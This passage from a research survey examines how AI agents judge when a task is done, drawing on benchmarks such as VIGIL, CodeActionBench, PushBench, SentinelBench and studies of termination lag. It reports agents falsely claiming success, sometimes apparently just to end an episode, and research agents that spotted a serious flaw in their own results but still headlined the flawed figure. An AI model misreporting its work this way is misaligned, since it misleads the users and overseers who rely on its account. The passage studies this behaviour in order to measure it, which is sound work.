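In the defect example, the agent began with a 20% chance of a defect. Real projects rarely come with such a figure, and nobody has a complete list of defects to compare with those found so far. Capture-recapture estimates how many remain undiscovered. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

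Software engineers can do the same with two reviewers who inspect a program separately. Suppose the first finds 20 defects, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all defects, then the 15 on the second list are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different defects, so about two of the estimated 25 remain. If only 5 defects had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, with 30 found and 30 still in the program. The program would be much further from finished, even though the reviewers had found more defects.

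The stopping rule can use this estimate directly. Suppose two defects remain and a third reviewer, who also finds 60% of defects, charges 6 units. The reviewer would find 1.2 defects on average, so the review is worthwhile if each shipped defect costs more than 5 units.

The method assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent, meaning that a defect found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption often fails because some defects are easier to see than others. Suppose a program has 20 obvious defects that both reviewers find and 20 subtle ones that both miss. The estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20, so the reviewers seem to have found every defect when they have found only half. Two copies of one AI model are especially likely to lead to this error because they probably miss the same defects. Two different models, or a model and a person,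 would be a safer pair.

The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the code that reads files and the other on the code that draws charts, because their lists will overlap very little. Estimates based on small overlaps are also unreliable. With 5 shared defects in the second example the estimate is 60, but with 4 it would be 75 and with 6 it would be 50. Capture-recapture doesn't require a complete answer key, but someone still has to judge reliably whether each report describes a real defect and whether two reports describe the same one.

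### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Passing a benchmark's tests is one of many things a maintainer might care about. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

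Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of them mergeable. The original jobs had taken about 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates from a handful of patches, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

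METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) followed with a larger comparison. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR asked them to judge each one as they would in their ordinary work.

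The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, even when a colleague has already approved the work. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

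Some of the rejected patches were merely clumsy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. This suggests that projects have different standards, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may have been strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on SWE-bench, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success, was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers the size of this gap reliable but has little confidence in any trend over time.

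The tests seldom rejected valid patches in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. However, METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests among the tasks its model struggled with.

The comparison does not show that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a review. OpenAI likewise notes that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR says better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The models are also now well over a year old, and METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November 2026, contain no later comparison of this kind. Even so, the comparison shows that a patch can pass the tests without being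 ready to merge, and an agent that stops once the tests pass may have a third of the work left.

One response is to put more of the maintainers' standards into the verifier. *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that the software company Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and define what "mergeable" means for those projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers determine the score, and a patch that fails any item marked as a blocker gets zero. Blockers crudely indicate the stakes by marking the faults that no amount of other good work can offset. Like SWE-bench, though, FrontierCode gives the agent no credit for stopping at a sensible time.

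### Decisions that belong to the user

An agent can learn something about a project's standards by reading its code and past reviews. But it can't learn from them whether a client will like a draft or whether a manager would accept a cheaper, slightly less accurate analysis, so the person who commissioned the work has to decide.

*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark built around such decisions. It has 20 tasks for a single agent and 10 projects in which two or three agents work on connected parts. Each task contains a decision that belongs to the user and becomes clear only once the work is under way. The decision may concern a preference, a permission, the intended use of the result or whether to accept it. Chen and Chen excluded decisions that depend on facts the agent should look up or compute.

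A second model, called Jarvis, monitors the agent's work. When Jarvis flags a need for the user's judgement, it pauses the agent, sends the user one question and passes on the answer. Another model simulates the user, with a fixed profile of private information for each task. Checkpoints for the work's quality, safety and fit with the user's decision give a score out of 100.

With no access to the user after the first request, six models scored between 51 and 59 on the single-agent tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 alone and 83.1 when GPT-5.6-Sol acted as Jarvis and asked an average of 0.7 questions per task. Claude Opus 5 rose from 58.1 to 77.7. When GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, acted as Jarvis for Claude Opus 4.8, it asked more questions, 0.85 per task, but the score reached only 71.3.

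Asking the user is a third option besides continuing and stopping. By the same rule, a system should ask when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Chen and Chen measure the benefit per question, which was 0.34 of the full scale for Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6-Sol. They don't set a value for the user's attention because it varies between users.

We should expect smaller gains than these in ordinary work, because Chen and Chen selected tasks in which one answer from the user could make a substantial difference. Only one of the 20 single-agent tasks is mainly about reviewing a finished product, so we can learn little about acceptance from the averages. Because Jarvis asked the questions, the scores don't measure whether the working agent would have recognised that the decision was not its own to make.

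## Can agents tell whether they have finished?

How much work is enough depends on the stakes, which few benchmarks specify. It is easier to test whether an agent can tell when its work meets a fixed standard. The evaluator needs a key hidden from the agent, such as a set of tests or a record of the true state of a simulated world. The agent also has to make a completion claim, which states whether the task is done. The evaluator can then check both the work and the claim against the key, which gives four possible results.

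| | The agent says the task is done | The agent says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The task is done | Correct finish | Missed finish |
| The task is not done | False finish | Admitted failure |

As with faulty patches, users are better off when an agent admits failure than when it falsely claims to have finished. A missed finish wastes effort because the agent keeps working or somebody redoes work that was already good. An agent can also miss a finish by saying nothing. Evaluators should separately count runs that reach a limit on time, steps or money before the agent says whether it has finished.

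The evaluator also has to look at successes and failures separately. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and claims success every time. Its claims are right 80% of the time, but it has shown no judgement, because it would have claimed success whatever happened. Another agent also completes 80 tasks, but it recognises 76 of its successes and admits 15 of its 20 failures, so its claims are right 91% of the time. The two agents differ most on the failed tasks, where the first was wrong about all 20 and the second about 5.

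### Finishing without noticing

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VIGIL that scores an agent's work separately from its claim to have finished. The test has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight kinds of task. In a typical episode, the agent has to find a lamp and switch it on. At each step it receives one picture from its own viewpoint, and it can move, look around, click on an object or file a report. It remembers up to 20 turns and has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task.

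The software never tells the agent whether an action worked. After clicking on the lamp, the agent has to judge from the next picture whether the lamp is on. If the software sent a confirmation message, the agent could report correctly just by repeating it.

The agent must end each episode with a report that gives a status, such as success, fail, on, off, open or closed. A fixed rule compares this status with the true state of the simulated house. Chen and colleagues calculate two scores:

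W = the share of episodes that end with the house in the required state

B = the share of episodes that end with the house in the required state *and* a report that correctly describes it

If the agent runs out of steps before reporting, the episode adds nothing to B, even if the lamp is on.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B did the physical part of the tasks about equally well, with W scores of 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao's B score was 37.1% and InternVL's was 17.4%, because Doubao correctly reported 92% of the goals it reached and InternVL only 44%. InternVL reached the required state in 399 episodes but never filed a report in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movements around the house.

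Slow recognition doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied in detail reported correctly, they did so an average of only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. A model that is better at the tasks also doesn't necessarily report better. A version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before it acts had a lower W than the ordinary version (30.7% against 39.2%) but a higher B (26.4% against 18.9%).

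An agent might also fail to report because it has used most of its steps bumping into furniture. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action, which told the models whether the object was too far away to use and whether something had blocked the agent's path. Neither signal indicates whether the task is done.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's W rose by 13.9 percentage points and its B by 13.0, while Doubao's rose by 12.1 and 12.6. These models already reported most of the goals they reached, so helping them reach more goals raised both scores. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model trained for robotics, gained 3 points in W and none in B. The number of times InternVL's path was blocked fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but its B rose by only 1.5 points because it failed to report goals it had reached about as often as before.

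Trouble with movement therefore explains only part of the difference between models. The InternVL result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the signals didn't help it reach more goals either (its W fell slightly). The 201 episodes in which it had already reached the goal are better evidence that it often fails to recognise or report a finished task.

### When the claim is false

A small gap between W and B does not necessarily show good judgement, because the gap counts only goals that the agent reached but failed to report correctly. It can never be larger than W, so an agent that never reaches a goal has a gap of zero however many false reports it makes.

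Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, comes close to this. Its W was 25.2% and its B was 21.1%, a gap of only 4.1 points, yet it filed a false report in 69.9% of all episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 1.3 points and filed false reports in 24.6%. Doubao, which looked much better than InternVL, is good at reporting success when it has succeeded but much worse at recognising when it hasn't. It filed false reports in 37.2% of episodes, so more than half of its failures ended with one.

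In 65% to 88% of the false success reports, depending on the model, the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues can't tell from the logs whether the model misjudged its progress or reported success to end the episode. The extra movement signals cut Claude Sonnet 4's false reports by 23 points, but its B rose by only 0.9. The model kept going for longer, and more of its episodes ended without a report.

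The clearest errors of judgement come from the 125 episodes in which the agent only has to report whether a visible object is open or closed, or on or off. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.4% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%.

B gives no credit for an admitted failure, so an agent that correctly reports that it couldn't switch on the lamp scores the same as one that falsely claims it did. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately and tests newer models. Its agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or opening a microwave. An agent ends its attempt by calling a function named "done" with a claim that it has succeeded or failed. A hidden verifier then checks whether the objects are where they should be or, in four of the tasks, whether a required event took place.

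Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and scaffold, with 75 attempts each. These are the counts for the three most successful:

| Model and scaffold | Done and said so | Done but denied | Not done but claimed | Not done and admitted | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own scaffold | 36 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 12 |
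| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 21 |

All three almost always recognised their successes when they made a claim, but they did worse on their failures. Among failed attempts where the agent made a claim, the claim was false in 3 of 17 cases for GPT-6 Astra, 13 of 27 for Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's scaffold and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. The rate for Opus was 48% with both scaffolds. As a share of all failed attempts, false claims made up 15% for GPT-6 Astra, 34% for Opus with the benchmark's scaffold and 27% for Opus with Claude Code. The share for Opus was lower with Claude Code because more of those attempts hit a limit before the agent could make any claim.

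GPT-6 Astra probably judges its failures better, but the counts are small. It also ran only in its own scaffold, so some of the advantage may come from that software. The weaker systems are harder to assess. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim, and Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 claims, 19 of which were false claims of success.

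### Stopping short

A coding agent can usually gather more evidence about its work than a robot can, because it can write and run its own tests. The agent may still stop before the work meets the evaluator's standard. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a program that processes satellite images. Each run generally had a 90-minute limit.

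A hidden grader divides each task into parts and scores each part from 0 to 1. A run's reward is the weighted average of these scores. A run passes if its reward is at least 0.95, and only 50 of the 782 runs passed. Partial credit shows how much of the task an agent had done when it stopped.

Li and colleagues sorted 660 failed runs by how they ended. This breakdown seems to be incomplete, because 50 passes in 782 runs would leave 732 failures. Time ran out in 518 runs, the agent chose to stop in 124, and the testing software failed in the other 18. The runs that timed out are weak evidence about stopping judgement, because most were far from complete. Their average reward was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

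Of the 124 runs that the agent chose to end, 14 had a reward of 0.75 or more. Li and colleagues call these false finishes, reasoning that an agent that stops so near the end must think it has finished. Some of the other 110 may also be false finishes in the broader sense, since an agent can believe it has finished when it has barely started. Kimi K2.6's early exits had an average reward of only 0.11. It may have given up, or it may have misunderstood the task and thought it was done. We can't tell which from the reward, but it would help if the agent stated at the end of the run whether it thought it had finished.

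Half of the 14 came from a single task, on which seven models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The models may all have overlooked the same fault, or the hidden checks may have required something that the instructions did not make clear, as happened in the SymPy task from SWE-bench. Li and colleagues put most of the reward on hidden cases that are harder than the visible checks, so that an agent has to look for faults the visible checks don't reveal. This design tests self-checking well, as long as the instructions imply everything the hidden cases require.

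*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by setting a number as the goal. In its benchmark, PushBench, an agent might have to find 50 files of a certain kind in a software project, or complete 20 small jobs such as checking a column in a spreadsheet. A verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the task is complete when it has accepted the required number of different items. When an agent stops before reaching that number, Cai, Zhu and colleagues call it false completion if the agent claims to have finished, and premature stopping if it ends the run or turns to the user for help without making that claim.

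In the small data jobs, premature stops were much more common than false completions. Cai and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold in which the agent could decide when to stop. Only two produced any false completions, in 16.7% of their runs, while 11 produced premature stops, in as many as 79% of runs. Counting every early ending as a false claim would have misclassified most of them.

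To stop agents from leaving early, Cai and colleagues tried software that refused to end a run until the verifier had accepted enough items. On the data jobs, three models in two scaffolds completed none of the tasks, with or without the software. It kept the agents going, but they used up their steps on things like inspecting the same items again. When the software also tracked which jobs remained and directed the agent to them, the success rate rose to between 25% and 50%.

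Blocking early exits helped in some file searches. In one scaffold, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 30.6% to 47.2%, and software that kept track of its progress raised the rate to 69.4%. Some agents therefore seem to fail because they lose track of what they have done, even when the target is a plain number. Commercial coding agents have this problem too. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine searches for 50 files but only three of nine searches for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist changed neither result.

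### Tasks that never finish

Some agents might do well on a test of completion claims by declaring success at a convenient moment. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed to catch this. It tests whether agents can wait for something to happen, with 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches $500. Events follow a ten-minute script, and the agent signals that it has finished by opening a contact form.

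In the simplest tasks, the agent succeeds if it opens the form at any time after the event. The designers chose the time of each event at random between ten seconds and ten minutes. An agent that ignored the website and always opened the form at nine and a half minutes would therefore pass about 95% of these tasks. It would react slowly, though, and SentinelBench also measures reaction time.

The benchmark therefore includes 20 "no-operation" tasks. They look like the others, but the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. The agent that always opens the form would fail all 20. But a good score on these tasks means little by itself, because an agent that never opened the form would pass all 20 and fail the other 80. GPT-4o with a basic waiting tool passed all 20, but only 14% of the tasks that required action on the website.

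Maldaner and colleagues tested three models, each with two different waiting tools. Five of the six combinations passed 19 or 20 of the no-operation tasks. GPT-5.4 passed only 14 with a tool that paused for a set time, but 19 with one that watched the page for changes that met the condition. An agent's stopping behaviour can therefore depend heavily on its scaffold.

The logs show that GPT-5.4 did not always think the event had happened when it opened the form. In one case it opened the form to say that it had checked the user's chats and found no message mentioning them. This was true, but the user had asked it to keep watching. SentinelBench counts opening the form as a claim that the task is done, so this run looks like a false claim of success, although the agent had only given up waiting. Stopping early became a bigger problem when Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to as long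 as 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 then passed 56 of the 100 tasks with the pausing tool and 69 with the watching tool, and most of the failures with the pausing tool came from stopping too early.

### Finding a flaw and reporting anyway

An agent may also detect that its work is inadequate but still submit it as finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often did this in scientific research. The study gave 100 tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of model and scaffold. The agents had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review their own work. Another agent then read the code, data, logs and report from each of the 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

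One of these is premature termination, or giving up at the first sign of difficulty. Fei and colleagues group it with two other failures to change a plan, namely making endless small adjustments to one approach and sticking with an approach that has failed. Together, the three account for only about 3% of the failures the judge recorded. Every run had a fixed budget, so pressure to save resources may have caused some of the premature terminations.

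The most common failure, which the judge found in 660 of the 800 runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its work but delivered the report without fixing it. In one run, an agent comparing ways to forecast heating and cooling demand reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had hardly learned anything and did little better than predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It could easily have retrained the network or added a simple comparison, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

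The exact frequency of this failure is uncertain. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes this failure, because these labels require more interpretation. Seventy of the tasks also have no measurable target, so the judge had to assess the research itself without a hidden key. A flaw that the agent describes in its review is not fully concealed, although someone who reads only the abstract will miss it.

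Even a much lower rate would be a problem for tests that only ask an agent whether its work is complete. The forecasting agent would probably have answered correctly, since it had already described the flaw, but recognizing the flaw did not lead it to revise the report. An evaluator has to check what the agent submits as well as what it says about the work.

### A finish line set by someone else

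In VIGIL, CodeActionBench, PushBench and SentinelBench, the agent has to recognise when it has met a criterion that someone else set. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that most of their success criteria are objective rather than matters of judgement. An agent could recognise when it has met every criterion in these benchmarks and still be poor at deciding what should count as finished.

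The pass threshold also affects which runs count as false finishes. If Li and colleagues had required a perfect reward instead of 0.95, the average pass rate in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would have been 3.2% instead of 6.4%. A run in which the agent chose to stop at 0.97 would then have counted as a false finish instead of a correct one.

A sensible decision to stop can look like a mistake in these tests. In the earlier example of a program with a 20% chance of containing a defect, the agent should ship it unchecked if a defect would mean losing only 15 units. But a test of completion claims would record a false finish one time in five, and an agent trained to avoid every false finish would learn to run checks that aren't worth running. To measure stopping judgement properly, an evaluator would have to tell the agent how much it would lose through an error and how much it would spend on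 further work, then score the decision on both.

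## Do agents work on after the task is solved, and does it help?

Testing an agent's claim that it has finished shows whether the claim was correct, but not whether the agent could have stopped sooner. To detect a delay, an evaluator has to know the state of the work at every step.

### Testing every patch

Cim and colleagues tested this with software that sits between the agent and the model. Each time the agent requests its next step from the model, the software first saves a copy of the agent's changes to the code. After the run, the researchers apply the benchmark's hidden tests to every distinct saved patch. The agent never receives the results, so the measurement doesn't affect its behaviour.

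Let S be the last step of a run and F the first step at which the patch passes the hidden tests. Then:

termination lag = S − F

share of the run after the first correct patch = (S − F) ÷ S

An agent that first has a correct patch at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80% of the run. If it broke the patch at step 30 and repaired it at step 35, the lag would still be 40, because F marks the first success. If it never repaired the patch, the run would end in failure, and Cim and colleagues count such runs separately from their lag figures.

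Their core experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, in the OpenHands scaffold. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. They also ran two commercial models on Verified.

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (median step) | Lag (median steps) | Share of the run (median) | Runs that reached a correct patch but ended with a broken one |
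|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% | not given |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% | 4% |

The same share of a run can represent different amounts of extra work. On Multilingual, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Laguna-XS.2 both spent a median of 54% of their solved runs on work after the first correct patch, but this was 10 steps for Haiku and 56 for Laguna. Late steps also tend to use more tokens than early ones, because the model reads a longer history each time. On Verified, Laguna's input was typically 78% longer at the last step than at the first correct patch.

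After the first correct patch, agents spent most of their steps checking their work. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project made up 48% to 63% of these steps, and reading files or reviewing changes made up another 15% to 29%. Agents rarely edited the source code again, except for Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where edits made up 19% of these steps.

Those few edits can ruin a correct patch. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, a later edit spoiled a patch that resembled the human contributor's. In five of those 97, the earlier patch was identical to the human's, and restoring the saved copy solved the task. Many of the other 92 patches may never have worked, because only about half of the text had to match for a patch to count as similar.

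### What the agent knows at the time

A long lag may not reflect poor judgement, because researchers calculate F using hidden tests that the agent can't see. Qwen3-Coder's first edit on Verified was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch. But Qwen3-Coder solved only 43.8% of the tasks, so its first edit was correct in only about 36% of all runs. The 36% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to submit the first edit, because the agent can't tell at that point whether the run will later count as solved.

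Lag also includes the steps spent checking but leaves out much of the benefit. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 70 of them correct, and spends ten steps checking each one. The checks lead it to repair 15 of the 30 wrong patches. In the 70 runs where the patch was already correct, the ten steps count as lag. In the 15 runs where checking led to a repair, the steps come before F, so they don't count. If the agent stopped checking, its lag would fall, but it would solve 70 tasks instead of 85.

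The score also cannot rise once a patch passes the hidden tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications (precise mathematical statements of what the code must do) for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found counterexamples to about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every hidden test. If an agent found and repaired such a fault at step 30, Cim and colleagues' method would record only a longer lag. The comparison is therefore biased against continuing, because the method detects when further work breaks a patch but misses any improvement beyond what the tests check.

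Stronger tests would reduce this bias. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes how to add tests that reject plausible but incorrect patches. Because the lag always depends on which tests are used, adding such tests would make F come later in some runs and remove part of the lag. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that additional tests can also reject valid fixes, which would make F too late.

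An agent may also have a correct patch without good reason to trust it. According to *AgentLens* (2026), 10.7% of the passing runs on 47 SWE-bench tasks were lucky passes, in which the agent reached a correct result through a weak process, such as trying one change after another until something worked. We want such an agent to keep checking.

For these reasons, a long lag is weak evidence of bad judgement. Cim and colleagues say that some verification is necessary, and they treat the lag as the most an agent could save by stopping as soon as it solves the task.

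### Starting from the agent's own tests

It is fairer to measure from the first time the agent's own tests pass, because the agent can see that result. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, did this for about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. Using a method they call anytime evaluation, they recorded or replayed the commands in each run, ran the hidden tests on the intermediate patches, and calculated the run's total cost up to each command.

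The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, it issued 18 more commands after its tests first passed, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, it issued 44 to 51 more commands after its tests first passed, which accounted for 66% of the cost.

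To judge whether this work is worthwhile, Yang and colleagues define the utility of a run as

U = λQ − cost

where Q is 1 if the submitted patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the value of a solved task. They measure cost in tokens, weighted by price. If a solved task is worth 1,000,000 tokens, a rule that saves 30,000 tokens per run is worth using only if it lowers the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

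Recorded runs can show exactly what a stopping rule would have done if the rule only ends the run or chooses among patches the agent has already made, and uses only information available at that point. The recording must also include everything the rule and the scoring depend on. The agent then receives the same inputs up to the stopping point with or without the rule, so it behaves the same way until then. Asking the agent whether it has finished would change what it does next, so testing that requires new runs.

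As a check, Yang and colleagues compared the final patches from replays and saved copies with the originals, and 4,009 of 4,012 matched. Some intermediate states may still have differed even where the final patches matched. But comparing two rules on the same runs removes much of the random variation between runs. For one comparison, they calculate that detecting a 2-point change in the success rate would take 56 tasks with this method. With independent runs it would take about 1,200, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

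The rule they examined most closely ends a run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, it saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the rule's effect on quality only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2 points. It didn't, so the test failed to establish that the rule preserved quality. (They registered this criterion in their own dated records, not with an outside body.)

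Correcting a scoring error reversed the conclusion of an earlier analysis of the same runs, which had found no loss and passed the test. The scoring had missed some changes that agents had staged, meaning marked for inclusion in the next saved version of the code, so some patches looked empty when they weren't. The reversal suggests that claims about stopping without loss can be fragile when the effects are only a point or two.

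### Why the same rule costs more in one scaffold

The loss from early stopping can be broken down into three quantities:

change in success rate = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule would end early, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent, if left alone, would submit a different patch. The net repair per change, δ, is the share of these changed patches that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong.

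For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule applied in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. The loss was therefore 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the model's later changes were about as helpful, with a net repair of 0.07, but it changed the patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss across all runs was 0.3 points.

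For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the net repair was −0.18. Its later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping it after two passes raised the success rate by 0.9 points and cut the cost by 13.5%. An evaluator can measure r, u and the saving without an answer key, but needs one to measure δ.

The work that Qwen3.6-27B did after its first pass in SWE-agent was far from idle. It turned 24 failing patches into passing ones and broke 3 that had passed, a net gain of 5.4 points over 386 runs. Whether that was worth the cost depends on the value of a solved task. Yang and colleagues calculate how valuable the task must be to justify waiting for one more pass:

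λ = increase in average cost ÷ increase in success rate

In SWE-agent, each additional pass up to the fourth raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points and used 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens per extra task solved, depending on the pass. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each extra solved task cost $0.80 to $8.40, which most software teams would pay to have a bug fixed.

The results for Mini-SWE-agent were less consistent. On 178 of the tasks, waiting for further passes changed the success rate by at most 0.1 points, so stopping at the first pass was best even if a solved task was worth 10 million tokens. On another 115 tasks with the same model, stopping at the first pass lowered the success rate by 3.0 points, and letting the agent finish was best at that value.

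Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, offer a way to think about these differences. Their controller keeps an estimate, b, of the chance that the current patch is correct. Revising the patch raises that chance only if

(1 − b) × chance of fixing a wrong patch > b × chance of breaking a correct one

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of the patches that passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden ones, so b is roughly 0.7. At that rate, revising helps on average only if it is more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a wrong patch as to break a correct one. Running more tests before editing can help by showing whether the patch is wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues found their controller most useful when full verification took a lot of resources and the less demanding checks were informative but imperfect.

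### How much could perfect stopping save?

Yang and colleagues also calculate hindsight bounds, which are the most a stopping rule could save if it had access to the hidden tests. One version can stop the agent only when the agent's own tests pass, or at the end of the run. It stops at the first of these points with a correct patch, or at the cheapest point if none has a correct patch. For Qwen3.6-27B, this would save 25% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent without reducing the number of tasks solved. For models whose own tests rarely pass, it would save at most 5%.

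The twice-passed rule achieved 68% to 77% of the maximum saving these bounds allow for three models in mini-SWE-agent. A better rule that also waited for a passing test could add at most the remaining 23% to 32%.

The other version can stop after any command and would save 73% to 90%. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75%. Of that, 39 points come from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, often before the agent has tested it. The other 36 points come from abandoning, after one command, the 30% of runs that never succeed, though no real agent could know that early that it was going to fail.

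*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a small monitoring model that avoids some of the waste from hopeless runs. It was trained on completed runs labelled with their final results. Every few steps, it reads the agent's three latest actions and their results, estimates the chance of failure, and ends the run if that chance is too high.

When GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the monitor ended 6 of the 119 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 306 that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, the cost per solved task fell by 24%, but the monitor ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, which is a poor result for anyone who needed those tasks done. The monitor did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Pro, where it cut the cost per solved task by 31% and kept 92% of the successes.

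Better predictions don't necessarily save money. Claude Opus 5 predicted Sonnet's failures on Verified more accurately than the small monitor, but using it raised the cost per solved task by 35% because having it read the runs was so expensive.

Running checks only at certain steps can also reduce their cost. A preliminary experiment in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) had a model score the agent's possible next actions before it took one. The agent solved 76.0% of the tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost when this was done at every step, and 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost when it was done only in the closing steps. The difference in success is too small to mean much, but the saving is large. Some of the activity that Cim and colleagues count as lag may therefore come when checking is most worth its cost.

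### Telling, asking and training an agent to stop

Instructions seem to be only part of the reason agents keep working after they solve a task. The standard prompt in mini-SWE-agent tells the agent to test edge cases before finishing. Yang and colleagues replaced this with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed, but the cost fell by only 8.4%.

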